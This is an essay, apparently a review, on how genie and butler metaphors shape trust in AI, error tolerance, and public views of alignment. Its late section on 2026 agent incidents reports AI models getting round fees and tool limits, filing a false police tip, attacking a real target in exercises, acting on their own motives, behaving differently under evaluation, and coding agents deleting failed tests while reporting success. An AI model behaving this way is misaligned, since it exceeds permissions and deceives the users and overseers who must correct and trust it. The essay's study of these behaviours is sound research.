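In 2020, Khadpe and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work on AI metaphors starts from. They had 140 people plan a trip from Montreal with what seemed to be a chatbot but was really one of five customer-support workers, who answered from a fixed database of flights and hotels. The researchers told most participants that the bot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant, and told the rest nothing. Other people had already rated the toddler and the teenager low in competence, and the executive and the professional high. They had also rated the toddler and the professional as warmer than the other two. The workers didn't know which description a participant had read, so any difference in how participants judged the bot should come from the description.

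The first row below comes from a separate group of 80 people, who read a description but never used the service. All scores are out of 5.

| | Low competence (toddler, teenager) | High competence (executive, professional) |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in trying it | 1.50 | 2.95 |
| Usability expected before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability reported after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
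| Desire to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

After the chat, people who had expected less were happier with the service and more eager to keep using it, as contrast theory predicts. But low expectations also put people off trying a service in the first place, and hardly anyone wants to try a travel agent modelled on a toddler. A company that promises competence will therefore attract more users but may find it harder to keep them.

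Most of the effect may come from the oddest description, the toddler. In a second experiment, with about 20 people per metaphor, intention to adopt was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a young student, 3.45 for a recent graduate and 3.35 for the trained professional. Only the toddler's score was statistically different from the others. Expecting a toddler and getting a fluent adviser with a hotel database is a bigger surprise than any real product is likely to provide.

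By contrast, people who had read a warm description were more willing to cooperate with the bot (4.23 versus 3.85) and chatted with it for about four minutes longer, which fits assimilation. But they were not clearly more likely to adopt it, and after the chat they rated it barely warmer than the others did.

Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people are less forgiving of mistakes by an AI they expect to be competent. This is an inference, because they never compared a bot that made mistakes with one that didn't, although the workers did apologise when someone asked for details missing from the database. Even the people who had expected a professional rated the service as more usable than they had predicted, so on that measure they weren't disappointed, only less pleasantly surprised than the others. The one question about tolerating errors went to the 80 people who never used the service.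 The researchers averaged it with a question about cooperation, and the average was higher for the competent bots (2.80 against 1.58).

The experiment is also weak evidence about butlers, because Khadpe and colleagues mention "an experienced butler" as an example of a metaphor but never tested it. The closest metaphor they tested was the trained professional, which is both warm and competent. It drew the most interest beforehand (3.35) and the lowest intention to adopt in the second experiment. The butler metaphor might have the same effect if people think of a butler mainly as competent.

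### Overselling a real chatbot

A newer experiment used real LLMs and more believable descriptions, and the result was closer to assimilation. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. Each person first saw a page introducing the model, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a better model than theirs for another third, and described a worse one for the rest. They then worked with their assigned model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny phrases to fit sets of initials.

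Before starting, the oversold group rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the undersold group rated theirs at 4.79. After three tasks, the oversold group's rating had fallen and the undersold group's had risen, but the oversold group's was still higher, even though two thirds of that group were using the weakest models in the study and two thirds of the undersold group were using the strongest. In terms of the formula, $w$ was above zero.

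The drop among people who had been oversold on the model shows that they noticed a shortfall. Ratings fell when people thought the model had failed to meet their expectations and rose when they thought it had exceeded them. The quality of the finished work, as scored by another LLM, did not predict the change. Those scores were rough, since they agreed only modestly with those of human judges, who also agreed only modestly with one another.

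Expectations may have backfired in 2020 but persisted in 2026 because participants answered different questions. People asked whether they would use a service again are likely to compare it with what they hoped for, while people rating a model's intelligence may draw on what they read about it. The 2020 descriptions were also far more extreme, and the service was a competent human. I would give the 2026 result more weight for today's chatbots, because people usually learn about them from product pages and rarely see them compared to toddlers.

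### Algorithm aversion and the belief in perfect automation

Unlike these two experiments, older research controlled how often the machine went wrong, and it suggested that people judge machines harshly for their errors. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to spot a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. One explanation is a belief in perfect automation. People expect a machine to be right nearly every time, so its errors stand out. The genie conception is close to the most extreme form of this belief.

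*Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave this reaction its usual name. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it forecast better than the person. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

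Later work has found many exceptions. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes a study in which people made numerical estimates with advice from ChatGPT and gave the advice more weight than their own first guesses. They gave it less weight when its explanation hinted that the advice was poor. This looks more like sensitivity to the quality of the advice than a general dislike of algorithms.

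The best recent test is *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward for each diagram it got right. The bidding rules made it sensible to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

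| Failures seen, out of 10 | Average bid | Value of the chance at that failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column shows what each tool earns per attempt on average, which is 45 cents for a tool that works nine times in ten. People bid less for tools that made more errors, but bids fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20. People underbid most for the best tool and came close to the right price for the worst. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions to the tool and may have doubted they could match the demonstrations. Still, bids would have fallen much more if people had abandoned the tool at its first mistake.

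### How people generalise from an error

After an error, a user also has to decide what else the AI is likely to get wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of people making this kind of judgment across 79 tasks. People saw what an LLM got right or wrong, then predicted where else it would succeed. Their predictions followed a consistent pattern, but the models' performance often didn't match it. As a result, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, especially when the stakes were high.

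In a hypothetical case, a strong model answers a difficult chemistry question correctly, so a user trusts it with a simpler-looking one about mixing cleaning products, which it gets wrong. A weak model would have failed the first question, so the user would not have relied on it for the second, where a wrong answer could cause harm.

The user's reasoning would be sound if the chemist were a person. People who can do advanced chemistry can nearly always do basic chemistry, so someone who fails at the basics probably can't do the rest. AI abilities are more uneven. A system may fail at things people find easy and succeed at things they find hard, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier". *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, and still expected this after seeing evidence that they weren't.

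Picturing AI as human-like can therefore lead people to trust it too little or too much. People who picture a butler may see the AI get a simple sum wrong and stop asking it for translations, which it does well. Or they may see an excellent translation and trust its arithmetic. People who picture a genie have less reason to make the first mistake, because they aren't comparing AI to a person, but they are just as likely to make the second.

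Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones. Earlier work had pointed that way. For example, Raux and Dreyfuss's *Human Learning about AI* (2025) found that people think an AI is less accurate when it fails at something easy. But the average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could well be chance. On a questionnaire, though, easy failures did lower people's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be. So failing at an easy task may lower people's opinion of an AI without much changing what they will pay to use it.

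Among people who had seen five easy failures, those who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI reacted more strongly, bidding about 9 cents less than those who often do. The researchers found this only by exploring the data afterwards, so it needs to be tested again. People who know little about AI may rely more on comparing it with humans, which would explain the lower bids.

Errors also affect trust across unrelated tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 people made 7,200 decisions while using an AI for three kinds of task. Their experience in one task affected what they expected in the next. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which reanalyses what appears to be the same experiment, lists the tasks as grammar, travel and questions about images. After each answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how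 likely it was to be right in future.

Carrying some expectation over from one task to another is reasonable when you know nothing else about a system. But within each task, participants changed their estimates less than the evidence warranted. So if the AI started badly on grammar, they could trust it somewhat less on travel, and several good travel answers would not fully restore that trust.

### Advisers that are always wrong

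In all these experiments, the researchers made sure people knew when the AI had failed. Chatbot users seldom have such help, and the four experiments by Jones and colleagues show how much difference knowing about failures makes.

Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an LLM that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, one version always argued for the right answer and another always argued for the wrong one. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant. The table gives the share of participants it persuaded.

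| Participant's view of the fifth question | Learned the correct answers along the way? | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

When people got no feedback, an assistant that had been wrong all four times persuaded nearly everyone who was unsure and almost half of those who were sure of a correct answer. Feedback helped a great deal, but people who had just learned of four errors in a row still followed the assistant 61% of the time when they were unsure. About 40% of people that unsure would be expected to switch by chance, so the 61% overstates the assistant's influence.

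The 67% also needs careful reading, because in the last two rows the assistant always argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation, so everyone it persuaded gave up a correct one. They had decent grounds for doing so, since the assistant had been right every time before and the feedback had shown them that two of their own confident answers were wrong. The assistant's good record led people to trust it, which made its one error more harmful.

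Even without feedback, people noticed some bad arguments. In the early conversations of the third experiment, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, but 48% when it argued for a falsehood. In the second experiment, people rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one, yet they then followed both equally. People seem able to reject a claim without concluding that its source is unreliable, and they seem to need someone to confirm the error before they trust the AI less.

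This is a problem for both theories of expectation, because contrast can't make people harsher about an error they haven't recognised, and a lenient reaction may only mean that they missed it. A study that finds people "forgiving" AI should first check that they noticed the error.

The fourth experiment compared an LLM with human advisers and gave every participant feedback. In the last conversation, an LLM that had been right four times persuaded over 90% of people, against 55% for one that had been right only twice. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%. Errors therefore reduced the LLM's influence more, as algorithm aversion would predict, but the LLM with the poor record still did about as well as the humans with the good one. The experiment isn't a clean test of aversion, because the researchers didn't tell participants what kind of adviser they had, and about half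 of those with a human adviser thought they had an AI. The LLM's messages were also four times as long as the humans', and it may have argued better.

In their first conversation, before the LLM had any track record, 83% of people who disagreed with it switched to its answer. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and is lost rather than gained. They didn't ask how participants pictured AI, so the high initial trust could come from a belief in AI's abilities or from the quality of the LLM's arguments. Hints without an argument were much less persuasive, which favours the second explanation.

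Participants also couldn't tell why an assistant was wrong. When they received feedback, they rated "it made errors" and "someone had instructed it to mislead me" as about equally likely explanations for the assistant that was always wrong. People who picture a loyal butler would presumably assume it had made errors, which would have been incorrect in this case.

The experiments probably exaggerate how often chatbots mislead people. Most participants were students with no money at stake, and the researchers had told the LLM to be as persuasive as it could, whereas an ordinary chatbot's errors are mostly accidental. But the lack of feedback is realistic, and it would be more serious with AGI if people asked it questions that nobody could check. Even users who meant to judge its mistakes harshly would then, like the participants without feedback, not learn when it was wrong.

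### Blaming the prompt

People may also blame themselves for a bad result. Beignon and colleagues argue that the story of AI as magic encourages this, just as the assistant story does. If AI is magic, a poor result means the user hasn't found the right trick yet and should try again. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that a struggling chatbot could explain that earlier users meant different things by the same question, and ask for a rewording. That would help if the request was ambiguous, but if the chatbot couldn't do the task, the user would be trying to fix a request that had nothing wrong with it.

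None of these studies measured whether picturing AI as a genie or a butler changes whom people blame for errors. Beignon and colleagues examined screens, not users. Anthis and colleagues came close when they asked people how hard it would be to get each diagram from the tool. People who thought they couldn't get one could answer either that the tool could do it but they couldn't work out the prompt, or that no prompt would work. The study used this question to check which diagrams seemed difficult. Comparing those two answers between people who saw one failure and people who saw five would show whether repeated errors shift blame from the user to the tool.

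Morabito and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. When inventing phrases, people who had read an inflated description sent more and shorter messages, in quicker succession. This suggests that they kept asking again, hoping for something better, as someone who pictures the model as a genie would be expected to do. But they were also more likely to report that the model had fallen short, so they evidently didn't put all the blame on their own wording. Across the whole study, people who came away feeling less capable of working with the model also tended to think less of the model, which is the opposite of what one would expect if blaming themselves more meant blaming the model less.

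*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) contains the most direct accounts of how users react to errors. It reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used LLMs, 68% said they had come across a hallucination, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% couldn't tell. Asked about the effect on their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one.

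The 49% shouldn't be read as forgiveness, because some of these people may never have noticed a hallucination and others had expected errors from the start. One described "great trust with a healthy degree of skepticism". The survey itself caused some of the large losses of trust by including an example of a hallucination. One participant, who had been using ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

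Many people adjusted their trust to the task. One person trusted the answers completely when a mistake wouldn't matter and "more like 70-80%" when the answer had to be correct. Checking followed a similar pattern, with 38% saying they always checked, 51% sometimes and 11% never. These answers are self-reported, and the researchers found that some people contradicted themselves, claiming to check everything but accepting the LLM's summaries without comparing them with the original.

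Ryser and colleagues report no participants who blamed a hallucination on a badly worded prompt. Participants who criticised users said they were too lazy to check or didn't think for themselves. However, the survey had no question about prompts, and people are unlikely to blame their own wording when a chatbot invents a book. They can much more easily blame their instructions for a bland cover letter or a picture with the wrong mood.

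An experiment on blame should therefore use tasks of that kind. Researchers could describe the same chatbot to one group as able to grant any request and to another as a servant who understands what people mean. The chatbot would then give both groups the same poor draft in response to a perfectly clear request. Researchers could record whether people reword the request, complain about the chatbot or give up, which would show whom they hold responsible. A third group given no description would show whether either picture changes people's reactions.

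## What people expect an aligned AI to do

Someone who blames a bad result on their own prompt and someone who blames the AI disagree about what the AI was supposed to do. The first expects it to follow the words of the prompt, while the second expects it to work out what the user meant. Alignment researchers were discussing this problem long before chatbots existed, often with genies and servants as examples, though their genie differs somewhat from the one most people picture.

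### The genie in alignment theory

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if a machine acts too fast for us to interfere, we need to be certain that we have given it the purpose "which we really desire" (quoted in Gabriel, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*). He compared the danger to stories about magic, such as the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods.

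The warning applies only when nobody can stop the machine. If a chatbot takes a request too literally, the user loses a minute rewording it. But an AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself using websites and other software, may email 400 customers before anyone notices the misunderstanding.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007) describes a device that brings about any outcome you specify, regardless of why you want it. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you ask for her to be far away from it. The building explodes and throws her body clear. You could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries, and every further condition will leave something out.

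Yudkowsky concludes that no wording of a wish is careful enough, because what you want for your mother depends on nearly everything you value. A genie is safe only if it shares your values, and then you hardly need to word the wish at all. Someone who pictures AI as a genie and responds by writing ever longer prompts has therefore missed the essay's point, though longer prompts may well help with today's chatbots.

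The developer's wish may matter more than the user's. Gabriel describes an AI agent that researchers trained to get a high score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The researchers' mistake was choosing score as the goal. Similarly, a company chooses what to reward in a chatbot's training before anyone types a prompt. If it chooses badly, even a perfectly worded request can go wrong.

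In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes between an oracle, which answers questions, a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign, which pursues broad aims without waiting for commands. He thinks the ideal genie would be a "super-butler" that takes commands as people meant them. He adds that such a genie would be close to a sovereign, presumably because an AI that knows what you would ask for has little need to wait for you to ask. Bostrom therefore sees the butler as a well-designed genie, whereas the earlier four-row comparison treats the two as opposites.

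### The butler and intent alignment

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the view of an aligned AI as a butler its standard definition in "Clarifying 'AI alignment'" (2018): an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He compares such an AI to a human assistant doing their best to help.

By this definition, an aligned AI can still make mistakes, because it can misread a request or not know enough to carry it out. A chatbot that invents a legal citation may be trying to help. Correct citations don't show that a chatbot is aligned either, since it may be trying to do something other than what you want.

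People who picture AI as a butler are likely to confuse knowing what someone wants with caring about it. A butler who knows exactly how you like your breakfast seems to be on your side, because a good servant does both. An AI needn't do both. Bostrom points out that a superintelligent AI could pursue the goal its designers gave it even if it understood perfectly well that they had meant something else.

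Part of alignment seems to come with competence. Gabriel wrote in 2020 that grasping the intention behind an instruction might require a complete model of human language, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meanings. LLMs have since learned a great deal of this from text, and the worry that AI wouldn't understand what a request was for now looks dated. But whether an AI acts on the intention it understands depends on its aims, and more ability doesn't guarantee better aims.

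### Loopholes

When people take a request too literally, it is often a sign of bad motives rather than poor understanding. The psychologists Sophie Bridgers, Tomer Ullman and their colleagues study loopholes, readings of a request that fit its words but not its purpose. For example, a child told to put the tablet down may understand the request but lay the tablet on the table and keep watching. In the researchers' experiments, people expected using a loophole to cause less trouble than openly disobeying, but more than doing as asked.

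If users judge AI in the same way, they will find an over-literal answer disrespectful. People who picture AI as a butler should mind most, because a loyal servant has no reason to look for loopholes, while people who picture a traditional genie should expect such answers. There seem to be no studies of whether people judge AI this way. Researchers could show people the same over-literal response from a human assistant and from an AI, then ask whether each had misunderstood the request or was being difficult.

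### One request, six kinds of alignment

Both pictures leave out much of what "aligned" can mean. Gabriel distinguishes between AI that follows a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. Gabriel also separates the preferences a person's behaviour reveals from those the person would have if rational and well informed.

In a hypothetical case, Nora, a recent widow, tells an AI agent, "Sell my house by Friday for as much as you can get." The cellar floods every winter, and she would rather not mention it.

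| What the AI follows | What it does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Accepts the highest offer, from a buyer who expects all her furniture too |
| Intentions | Accepts a slightly lower offer from a reliable buyer and leaves the furniture out of it |
| Revealed preferences | Accepts the first decent offer, because Nora has never liked to haggle |
| Informed preferences | Suggests waiting, because she would want to wait if she knew that a new railway station will raise prices |
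| Interests | Advises her not to sell at all, because she will be lonely without her neighbours |
| Values | Tells buyers about the cellar |

The picture of AI as a literal genie covers only the first row. A butler would also understand about the furniture, and one who had worked for Nora for years might know that she dislikes haggling and would want to hear about the station. A rather forward butler might even advise her to stay. Neither picture covers the cellar, because both include only an AI and the person it serves, and the buyer is a third party.

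Gabriel finds problems with nearly every row. Intentions can be misinformed or unethical, as Nora's intention about the cellar is. Revealed preferences are hard to infer because many sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour. Nora may hate haggling, or she may never have sold anything worth haggling over. Past behaviour is also a poor guide to rare situations, such as selling a house. And people who have had little may learn to want little, so an AI that follows their choices could help keep them in that position.

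The objection to preferences matters in practice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that efforts to align AI rely heavily on what people choose or click on, although a person can click on a link without benefiting from it. An AI butler that learns from these choices may serve even your worst habits very well.

Nora could read every survey of her house and still want to keep quiet about the flooding in her cellar. Gabriel cites the philosopher David Hume's view that a person can be fully informed, reason well and still want to harm someone. Better information therefore doesn't solve the problem, and neither does appealing to Nora's interests, since hiding the flooding may well be good for her. As Gabriel puts it, stealing may be in my interest, but that doesn't entitle me to steal.

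The remaining option is to align AI with values, which raises the question of whose values to use. Because people reasonably disagree about what is right, Gabriel prefers to look for fair principles that people with different moralities could accept, rather than for the one true morality to program into AI. Such principles could combine several rows of the table. One of his examples is John Stuart Mill's principle that people may do as they wish unless it harms someone else. Under that principle, Nora decides when to sell and at what price, and may ignore all advice about her neighbours, but the agent won't help her deceive the buyer.

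### The servant who is too loyal

A perfectly loyal AI is as dangerous as whoever it serves, and making an AI more capable or more loyal increases that danger. Gabriel points out that some preferences are malicious. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) objects that alignment research has tended to focus on serving a single operator, though it allows that this may be a useful step towards AI that serves society.

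A defender of intent alignment can reply that it was meant to solve only one problem. An AI that ignores its owner is dangerous whoever the owner is, so it makes sense to get AI to try to do what people want and use laws to limit what they may ask for, as we do with human employees. This is a fair argument about research priorities, but laws work better when employees have consciences. A human butler would probably refuse to poison a guest, and anyone planning a large crime has to find many people willing to help. An AI workforce that never refused would remove that obstacle.

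The earlier prediction that people who picture AI as a butler will see a refusal as bad service applies only to those who imagine a butler loyal only to their employer. Someone who imagines a butler with a conscience has no reason to object when a chatbot refuses to help with a poisoning. Surveys that ask whether AI is like an assistant don't distinguish between these two kinds of butler.

### Trust in the assistant and trust in its maker

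*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* separates trust in an assistant's ability from trust in its alignment, and trust in the assistant from trust in the company that develops it. Suppose an AI assistant books your flights. You may be trusting it, and its maker, in four ways:

| | Ability | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | It can find the cheapest suitable flight | It shows you that flight and not a dearer one |
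| Its maker | The company can keep your card details safe | The company doesn't train it to favour airlines that pay commission |

Being right about one of these doesn't make you much more likely to be right about the others. A year of smooth journeys is good evidence that the assistant can book flights, but weak evidence about whether commission affects which flights it chooses, because you would never see the cheaper ones it left out. People can therefore learn about ability from experience much more easily than about alignment.

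Many trust questionnaires combine accuracy and safety, as Cheng and colleagues' three questions did. Someone who pictures AI as a powerful, indifferent genie might rate it high on accuracy and low on safety, which would produce an average trust score. This may be one reason people who compared AI to a genie trusted it no more than others did. Separate results for the three questions would show whether this happened.

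The butler picture is also misleading because it leaves out the company that makes the chatbot. A chatbot is more like a butler on loan to the household from an agency that trained him, still gives him orders and can replace him overnight. People do seem wary of these companies. A Pew survey from April 2025 found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But a person can distrust a company and still like its chatbot, and the distrust may do little to make them check what the chatbot tells them.

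### What people want AI to refuse

Few people want a genie that grants every wish, at least if everyone gets one. In April 2026, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) asked 1,082 US adult citizens what publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do. Each person saw 10 of 15 items, including these:

| Item | Should be allowed | Should not be allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making illegal drugs | 4% | 86% |
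| Instructions for or encouragement of self-harm | 4% | 86% |
| Instructions for making weapons | 7% | 76% |
| Recommendations on how to vote | 8% | 73% |
| Definitive diagnoses or treatment plans | 18% | 59% |
| Medical information without a definitive diagnosis | 27% | 54% |
| Personalised legal advice | 27% | 45% |
| Advice on investments and finance | 39% | 34% |

People probably objected to different items for different reasons. An AI that explains how to make a weapon is dangerous if the explanation is accurate. Objections to AI diagnoses may come mostly from doubts about AI's ability, in which case they should fade as people see AI get better at medicine. Objections to voting advice could come from distrust of the companies. YouGov's question doesn't distinguish between these reasons, but developers would need to respond to each differently.

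The answers are also about rules for everyone, which may differ from what people want for themselves. In the same survey, 30% said they had used AI for health advice and another 22% would consider it, yet 54% thought AI tools shouldn't provide even general medical information. Some people may trust themselves, but not others, to use a chatbot's advice well. People's stated preferences can also differ from what they ask AI to do. Few of those who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues preferred an AI that tells them what to do, though many often asked for that.

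The survey shows that people don't want AI in general to be perfectly obedient, but not how they react when their own assistant refuses a request. Researchers could test this better by describing Nora's request and asking half the participants to imagine selling the house and half to imagine buying it. Everyone would then say whether an agent that insists on mentioning the cellar is a good one. If the sellers are much harsher, people want their own assistant to be loyal but everyone else's to be principled.

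### Control of superhuman AI

The surveys about more advanced AI ask whether anyone should build it, rather than what it should do when given an order. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, who first read short descriptions of the terms. Of these, 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. For expert-level AI the figure was 57%, with 40% wanting a halt until such proof exists and 17% wanting it never to be built. Only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible.

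The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its wording encourages agreement, since few people will say they want something unsafe. The general direction of its result is probably still right. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and even among heavy users 63% said so.

"Safe and controllable" combines two properties that are separate in the genie stories. A literal genie is controllable because it obeys every command, and dangerous for the same reason. An AI that protected people from their own bad commands might be safer but harder to control. Someone who wants both may be picturing Bostrom's super-butler, or may not have noticed a conflict. Asking whether a superhuman AI should obey an order it has good reason to think will hurt people would have made the survey more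 informative.

People's fears may also hint at what they expect from an aligned AI. The institute cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 74% of US adults were concerned that AI could concentrate power in technology companies, while 37% were concerned that it could end the human race. Concentrated power is mainly a worry about AI that does what its owners want. More Americans seem to worry about whom AI will serve than about whether it will destroy everyone, though people can be concerned about something they consider likely but mild.

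### An assistant with a will of its own

An AI servant can also develop aims of its own. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to this in four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks things up. Some read about an autonomous Corion, which turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to give up its calculations and read about wind. Others read that Corion was sentient, meaning it could sense and feel, and that it had enjoyed the breeze. In two of the experiments, some people read that it was both, and others that it was neither.

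Everyone then read about Corion's day at work, where the boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. They rated how much of a mind Corion had, whether AIs deserve moral consideration, how harmful AI might be and whether they supported bans on advanced AI.

Reading about an autonomous Corion made people see AI in general as more harmful in all three experiments that tested it. The effect was small, at about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment. Autonomy didn't make people more likely to support bans. Sentience had larger effects on how much of a mind people saw in Corion, but it increased perceived harm in only one experiment and had no clear effect in the other two. It increased support for bans in one experiment, reduced it in another and didn't change it in the third.

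People also inferred autonomy from sentience. Those who read only that Corion was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than those who read that it wasn't. A company that gives its chatbot feelings to make it likeable may therefore also lead people to think it has plans.

The experiments are less informative about obedience. Pauketat and colleagues didn't ask whether people would trust Corion, follow its advice or give it orders. Their autonomous Corion also both worked without supervision and chose its own goals, which are different traits in a servant. An agent that books a flight while you sleep is only working without supervision, and most of its users will want that. An experiment that varied the two traits separately would show whether people are put off by an assistant that acts alone or by one that stops doing what they asked.

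### How AI agents behaved in 2026

Several AI companies have published cases of agents doing things nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case involving its Claude models: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a token or fee that protected some data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

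Anthropic calls most of this "persistence". When Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping", according to a passage quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The article also describes a stranger case, in which Anthropic asked a Claude model to think up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form indicating it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police.

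The false tip fits the picture of AI as a genie quite well. The model did an example task on the page, as requested, and nobody had told it not to lie to murder investigators. People who picture AI as a butler would have had no reason to give that warning, because they would expect any sensible servant to know not to lie to investigators.

The workarounds are harder to match to one of these pictures. People who picture a genie expect results without needing to understand how it gets them, but here the problem was how the AI got them. They would have been ready for an AI that lets nothing stand in its way, but they would have looked for the fault in their own wording, and an ordinary request for data is hard to read as permission to get round a fee. People who picture a butler would have expected the AI to be devoted, but not to break rules to get them what they wanted.

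More serious incidents during cybersecurity exercises followed a similar pattern. Anthropic found that its models had acted wrongly, but only to solve the exercise they were given. They sometimes tried to stop the task, and they never tried to hide what they did. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, the model acknowledged that real harm was more likely and attacked anyway. This is some evidence against the idea that alignment comes with competence, since the model had recognised the reason to stop. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack.

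Neither the genie nor the butler picture covers an AI that works against its user. A traditional genie may resent its master, but people who compare AI to a genie are mostly thinking of its powers, and those who compare it to a butler imagine a loyal servant with no secret aims. In case studies by Anthropic, however, models pursued their own motives against instructions, for instance by protecting another model or steering a human colleague.

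Ordinary users may most need to be warned that AI can falsely report success. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. A user who pictures AI as a genie that grants wishes, or as a butler who admits when he has failed, would be unprepared for such a false report.

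Of the two pictures, the genie would have prepared people slightly better for what happened in 2026, because it at least suggests that a granted wish can come with nasty surprises. A contractor who gets paid on completion would have been a better picture than either. He knows what you want, but he may cut through a neighbor's fence to get it done, and he sometimes says the job is finished when it isn't.

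Many of these incidents come from tests, which may make agents look worse than they are in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its behaviour substantially, so some of the gap may come from models guessing wrongly what the researchers wanted. Zhang's figures come from real sessions, so they don't have this problem. If 2% is typical, a programmer who runs ten sessions a week would get a seriously misleading report of success about ten times a year.

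## Remedies that change what people believe before they use AI

A programmer who knows that AI agents sometimes report work they haven't done can check whether the work was done. The obvious remedy for a wrong picture of AI is to correct it in advance, with a lesson, a warning or a better analogy. This might change what people believe, how often they follow AI, or how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones. People who just become more suspicious will reject more right answers along with the wrong ones, so a drop in trust doesn't by itself show that a remedy worked.

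### Teaching how a model works

Few people know that a chatbot writes by predicting likely words. In theory, someone who learns this will realise that a fluent answer can be false and will check answers more often.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short AI literacy text on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen of the students, chosen at random, spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a brief general introduction. Everyone then saw ChatGPT's solutions to eight maths puzzles, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each one.

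| | Read the full text | Read the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions used | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right solutions rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Only the difference in the second row is statistically significant. Students who read the full text rejected nearly twice as many right solutions as the other group. They used right solutions 14.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 25 points for the other group. The text may have made them worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but with so few students, this difference could be due to chance.

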